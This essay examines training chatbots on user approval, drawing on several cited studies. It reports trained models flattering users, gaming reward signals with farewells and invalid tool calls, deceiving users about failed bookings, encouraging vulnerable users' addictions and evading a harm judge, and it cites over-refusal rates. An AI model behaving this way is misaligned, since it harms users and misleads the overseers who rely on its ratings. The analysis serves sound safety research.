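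Both errors do the most damage when they are concentrated in a few kinds of response. The ten harmful approvals that the filter misses stay in the training data and keep rewarding those responses. If all ten are for phishing emails, because the classifier is bad at recognising fraud, the policy may learn to write phishing emails even though the filter catches 90% of harmful responses overall. False alarms tend to fall on harmless answers that look dangerous, such as crime fiction or advice about overdoses. The reward model then has little evidence that people want those answers, whereas losing the same 5% of honest approvals evenly across all subjects would hardly matter.

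A false alarm does the least harm if the developer drops the rating instead of reversing it or giving the response a low reward. Even dropping makes sense only if removing one harmful approval is worth losing 5.5 harmless ones. That seems reasonable for stalking plans, but much less so for a slightly too flattering reply.

A second check can reduce the number of honest approvals lost. Suppose people review the 585 flagged responses with the same accuracy as the filter, and their mistakes are independent of the filter's. They confirm 81 of the harmful responses and wrongly confirm about 25 of the harmless ones. The developer then loses about 25 honest approvals instead of 495, and people read 585 responses instead of 10,000, but 19 harmful approvals remain instead of 10.

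Real false-alarm rates can be far above 5%. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's judgements of counselling replies with those of two mental-health experts. The model caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies the experts considered harmful. Reported agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Together, these figures imply that the model also flagged about half or more of the replies the experts considered harmless.

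Over-refusal is still common in current chatbots. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models identical prompts about biological research and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so it wasn't simply being more careful with riskier requests. The test doesn't show what caused the refusals, but a developer whose model already over-refuses has particular reason to worry about discarding approvals of harmless answers.

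### Correcting complaints about refusals

Someone also has to judge whether the output a user complains about was harmful. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' follow-up messages in real conversations from WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some of the complaints were about correct refusals.

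The researchers had a language model sort the follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction. For each complaint, the same model then checked whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. If the chatbot had refused a harmful request, the researchers treated the complaint as unjustified and corrected its label. They corrected about 572 labels this way, in a final dataset of 186,000.

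That 0.3% of the data had a large effect. The table shows how often the smaller of the two reward models preferred the better response in two safety tests, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Correct refusal of a sensitive request | Helpful answer to a normal request |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints left uncorrected | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Complaints corrected | 90.4% | 72.0% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the improvement on refusals, but the corrected model also preferred the worse response to 28% of normal requests, up from 3%. The data still included complaints about needless refusals, but apparently not enough to prevent this. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the correction reduces total errors only when at least 29% of requests call for a refusal. Few chatbots would get that many, though a developer could reasonably treat a harmful answer as worse than a needless refusal.

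The correction also applied only when a user's message was unclear. In those cases, the labelling model could mark an unsafe response down, but the method didn't check for harmful answers that users had clearly praised. If the stalker had written "Perfect, thanks" after getting his plan, the reward model would have trained on the plan as a top-rated response.

### What users notice that models miss

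Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) present evidence in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that a developer who tried to avoid such problems by ignoring users and letting a strong model judge every response would lose information that users provide. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model put errors into them. In one example, the model removed the word "inactive" from the conditions of an instruction to delete a website's inactive accounts, so the instruction would delete every account. Another model then tried to improve each answer, with or without feedback explaining how to fix the error.

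The feedback helped even a strong model, raising the share of errors it fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%. On 1,000 real user complaints, the share the model resolved rose from 70% to 89%. A smaller model went from 26% to 53%.

The researchers then took the real complaints that a model had resolved only with the user's help and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which of the two revised answers was better. Gemini chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the strong model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. Otherwise, it chose the answer that still had the problem or called a tie. It could detect an error when nothing else had changed, choosing an original answer over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time. But when the answers also differed in style, it often seemed to choose based on style.

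The result for real complaints is less certain than the one for planted errors. A model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its verdicts matched a person's well on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (kappa 0.24). The researchers also tested only revised answers and didn't train a model on the feedback.

The study excluded positive feedback and complaints that reflected only personal taste, and it wasn't about safety, so it also doesn't show that people who approve harmful output have some insight that others lack. It best supports listening to users about whether an answer worked, because users, unlike a model judge, have run the code or know what they meant by the question.

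Users who complain about a refusal may know something that makes the request harmless. A nurse who asks about lethal doses, for example, may have a good reason but not mention it. In Peng and colleagues' method, a model alone decided which of these complaints to overrule. Only about 572 corrections were enough to change the reward model substantially, so a person could have checked each one before training.

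## Do these weights hold once a model is trained on them?

Peng and colleagues corrected their 572 labels after the conversations had ended, but a model in training keeps writing new responses. If the reward is slightly too high for one kind of response, that kind becomes more common with each round, even if the original data had too few examples for anyone to notice the mistake. A weight that looks safe on old ratings can therefore fail during training, and both OpenAI and Meta have described such problems with real users' approval.

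### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered them, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

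An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.2 more than a flattering one on the main signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 more on predicted thumbs. Adding a thumbs reward with a weight of 0.3 cuts the candid reply's overall lead by 0.15, to 0.05. Suppose another change, such as fresher data, cuts the candid reply's lead on the main signal from 0.2 to 0.1, which is also harmless by itself. With both changes, the flattering reply is 0.05 ahead, and training makes it more common.

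Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with the old version's. The users seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's standard tests of model behaviour also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

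The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of rating. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how people use the chatbot. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them more and do better in the test. The expert testers used a different standard, since they knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage flattery.

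By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for flattery, to let problems such as deception block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing, and it planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These measures mostly add checks that don't depend on user approval. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't rule out training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings again.

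OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report the reward weights or a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on Love reactions, the heart emojis that Meta AI users can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples, 10% of them with a heart, and trained a classifier to predict whether a message would receive one.

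Hearts were chosen partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of messages with a heart on someone's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher.

The classifier worked very well on models that nobody had trained to win hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

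The approval classifier sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried using a simple safety classifier to filter out training examples that favoured unsafe behaviour, but this reduced the bias only slightly. One likely reason is that removing hearts from harmful answers doesn't add any to refusals, so the approval classifier still scores refusals lower than ordinary answers. They therefore kept the data largely unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward.

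Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The table combines these live results with tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
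|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness and safety both got worse, although the paper's introduction describes them as maintained. The helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, so the fall of 0.25 at a weight of 0.3 means that raters would prefer the old version's answer roughly 56% of the time. Unsafe responses rose by 1.4 percentage points at a weight of 0.1 and by about the same amount at 0.3. Lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore prevented most of the loss in helpfulness but not the loss in safety. The safety differences are small, though, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

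The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Nearly all messages still got none, and users who never react may have different tastes from those who do.

### "Sending love" and saying goodbye

The versions trained on hearts became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and began to end conversations. The version with the higher weight overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and in one case it said goodbye after every message from a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

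This happened because users often add a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, as a way of saying thank you. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The classifier learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the policy could produce a farewell much more easily than a conversation good enough to get a heart.

This is a mild case of feedback gaming. Training weakened the connection between a heart and a good conversation. Users gave hearts sincerely and made no mistakes, and a check on each user's reliability would have found nothing wrong. The classifier also correctly predicted that the new versions would get more hearts.

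The link between hearts and returning users may also have weakened. Han and colleagues measured it among people talking to a chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts. Someone who gives a heart to a premature goodbye may be no more likely to come back.

More serious harm could arise in the same way. The researchers found that the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Training a policy harder on this signal would give it little reward for telling users that a quarrel was their own fault.

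The way Meta combined its rewards may have made the problem worse. Each reward model had its own prompts, so the safety model scored answers to deliberately provocative requests while the heart classifier scored answers to ordinary ones. The safety model would not have directly scored a warm but harmful answer to an ordinary prompt. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, similar to the gate Meta used for safety in Llama 2. In the version they tested, they preferred the lower weight, at which they saw no repeated goodbyes.

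### Training on simulated users

Nobody could ethically train a chatbot to exploit real people with addictions just to see what happens. The researchers behind *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* used language models to play the users instead. They created four settings, with a total of about 128,000 opening situations:

- In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence, and want the chatbot to support what they feel like doing.
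- In the booking setting, users ask for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always fails, but users can't see the error message.
- In the advice setting, users wonder whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In the political setting, users ask questions that reveal their opinions.

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. The researchers then repeated four steps:

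1. The policy talks to the simulated users.
2. A language model playing each user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The conversations with the highest sixteenth of ratings count as thumbs-up, and those with the lowest sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest are ignored.
4. KTO, the method that learns from single labels, trains the policy on these ratings, and the new policy starts the next round.

The repetition matters because each round raises the standard for a good rating. In the first round, the best-rated reply to a gambler might be a sympathetic one. Once most replies are sympathetic, only those that sympathise more than the others get a thumbs-up, and after a few more rounds a reply may have to openly encourage the gambling to reach the top sixteenth.

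Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was considering taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more of them. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing. In the booking setting, the model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, and many more users went on to do the harmful thing. Results were similar for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

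At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour. This is a fair assumption in the booking setting, where nobody can see the error, but not in the therapy setting, where many real people would rate honest advice more highly. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into one group that approved of replies encouraging their harmful plans and another that approved of sound advice. The policy received a short description of each user, which for the first group included traits such as depending too much on the chatbot.

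Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and give everyone else suitable advice. In one example, a restaurant owner has been off methamphetamine for three days and fears he will lose his job. A model trained with 10% easily influenced users received the same message from him twice, with only the description of his character changed. It told him to take a small hit when he was described as overly dependent on the chatbot, but planned to help him see the dangers of relapsing when he was described as open to other ways of managing stress.

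The policy could also tell the groups apart by an irrelevant detail in the description. In another experiment, with equal numbers of each group, the easily influenced users' favourite colour was red and the others' was blue. The policy learned the difference faster than it had with the original traits. When the opening situations were identical for both groups, so that only the conversation could show which group a user belonged to, the policy behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of those with the others.

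### Why a small minority isn't safe

Just 2% of users can have this effect, even though the other 98% reward good advice, because the policy can treat different users differently. Suppose ordinary users approve of candid replies 80% of the time and indulgent ones 20% of the time, while easily influenced users approve of candid replies 30% of the time and indulgent ones 90% of the time. The table shows the approval three policies would receive.

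| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Easily influenced users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Indulgent with everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Indulgent only with the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A policy that can't tell the groups apart does best by being candid, because the majority outweighs the minority. One that can tell them apart does best by treating them differently. If $p$ is the share of easily influenced users, the average reward is

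$$(1-p)\,R_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,R_{\text{influenced}},$$

and the policy can make each term as large as possible on its own. The size of $p$ affects how much the policy gains, but not which reply earns the most from each group. A smaller group gives the policy fewer examples to learn from, so learning may take longer, but ordinary users' ratings don't push in the other direction.

The minority's size matters when the policy's input doesn't clearly show whether a user is easily influenced. With these numbers, the indulgent reply has the higher expected reward only if that input makes it more likely than not that the user is easily influenced. The majority's ratings then give some protection, which weakens as the chatbot stores more information about each person.

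Lowering the weight on all approval helps only if another signal penalizes indulgent replies to these particular users. In the example, they give indulgent replies 0.6 more approval. If a safety score subtracts 0.5 from each indulgent reply, that reply still scores 0.1 higher than the alternative at full weight, but at half weight its approval advantage shrinks to 0.3 and it scores 0.2 lower. If the safety score misses the harm and subtracts nothing, the indulgent reply scores higher at any weight above zero.

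Harmless replies to everyone else can keep the average harm below a limit, as with help for stalkers. The policy that exploits the 2% would even win an A/B test, since its approval is 1.2 percentage points higher than the candid policy's.

Similarly, in the simulations, after training in which 2% of users were easily influenced, the therapy model scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. But those tests included no users like that 2%.

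### Safety data and filters

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm. In the therapy setting, they improved the model's scores on the standard tests but not its behavior with the users it exploited. This fits the explanation above, since a model can learn to refuse the requests in a safety dataset and still encourage a dependent user to gamble.

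The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether a conversation was harmful before the policy trained on it. The researchers compared four versions:

| Version | How the judge decided | What happened to flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| General | A general instruction to spot harmful behaviour | Dropped |
| Principles | A written list of principles | Dropped |
| Five-point | A harm score from 1 to 5, with a cut-off of 2 | Dropped |
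| Negative | The same general instruction | Added to the thumbs-down examples |

The last version reverses a harmful approval instead of dropping it. The filters often reduced harm, but they failed in two different ways. None of the four was clearly the best, and combining the five-point scale with reversal didn't give the benefits of both.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge detected most of the harmful conversations, and those it missed were much less harmful. The policy still learned to behave badly, and the researchers concluded that borderline replies the judge had classified as harmless were enough to cause this.

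Suppose a gambler rates a firm warning 3, a sympathetic reply 5, a hint that one small bet won't hurt 7, and outright encouragement 9. The filter drops the encouragement, so the hint is the highest-rated reply left and gets the thumbs-up, while the warning gets the thumbs-down. Training then moves the policy away from warnings and towards hints. Encouragement is much more like a hint than a warning, so it becomes more likely too. The filter drops it again in the next round, but that doesn't teach the policy to avoid it.

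In these two settings, the judge would have protected users better if it had also checked replies before they were sent. A developer who trusts the judge enough to filter ratings with it can also use it to block harmful replies in the live chatbot, though checking every reply may be expensive.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. The filter stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A user who gives up the trip never finds out that the tool failed and might never become suspicious, whereas a lie about the booking would have been discovered at the airport.

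Reversing approvals can't fix this either, because it affects only the conversations that the judge flags. The penalty makes the known trick less rewarding, and training then reinforces whichever trick the judge doesn't flag.

Training on live feedback has exposed another problem with dropping examples. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, this let it avoid negative rewards.

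The same thing could happen with harmful approvals. Suppose a developer drops all ratings of stalking plans but keeps the thumbs-down ratings that stalkers give to refusals. Training then makes refusals less likely, and some of their lost probability goes to the plans. A developer who drops approvals of harmful answers should therefore also drop complaints about correct refusals, or give those refusals a good score from another source.

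### Training for an audience

Harmful output can also win the approval of a whole audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The model then trained only on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

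The prompts told the models to stay truthful, but training included no separate reward for truthfulness. The table shows the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, judged harmful before and after training with the second method.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
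| False claims in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the toll in the news story was at least 78.

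Some of these increases are tiny. Out of 1,024 items in each test, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 13, and its audience barely preferred the trained version. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where false claims rose from about 17 to 49. False claims in Llama's posts fell from about 80 to 57, even though the posts became more popular. Training for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful, and the result can depend on what the model was like beforehand.

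The effect of training can also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies. Populist messages rose by an average of 19% relative to their starting level and misleading pitches by 18%. But false claims in election messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

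These audiences had no way to check the claims. Reliability weights wouldn't have helped, because no group of voters was more hostile or careless than the rest. The training lacked a separate score for accuracy, which the developer could have produced by comparing each message with the product description or news story.

### How far can we trust simulated users?

A language model that plays a gambler may not rate replies as a real gambler would. The simulated users also rated every conversation, while only one in a thousand Meta AI messages gets a heart. Some details were openly artificial. The booking tool never worked, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful step always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

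The researchers reply that the danger exists even if only a few real people behave like this, since the policy learned to exploit 2% of users. That is a good argument, but it doesn't show how often a commercial chatbot would learn to exploit people. Real users might be harder to tell apart, and they might give too few ratings for the policy to learn from.

The rewards were unrealistic too. Except where the researchers added safety data, they trained the policy only on user approval, and they continued until approval stopped rising. OpenAI and Meta weighted approval alongside other rewards. The results are therefore a better guide to which behavior approval encourages than to how much harm would remain if a strong main reward opposed it. The judge was also a small model from 2024, and a better one might have detected the remarks about the weather.

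Evidence from real people supports parts of the simulated results. When El and Zou asked people to choose between the original and trained versions of Llama's sales pitches, they chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. But participants said only which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so the test didn't show whether they would still have preferred the trained version after learning which claims were false. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

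Meta's experiment shows that a policy can learn a shortcut to real users' approval, but not whether the policy learned to treat vulnerable people differently, because Han and colleagues divided their live results by type of conversation rather than type of user.

A developer could look for this without putting anyone at risk by sending the trained policy the same message with different user descriptions, as the researchers did with the restaurant owner. It is hard to know which details to vary, since even a favourite colour can become a signal. The developer could start with the harmful approvals already found. If the people who gave them share a detail the policy can see, the developer can add it to an ordinary user's description and check whether the advice gets worse.
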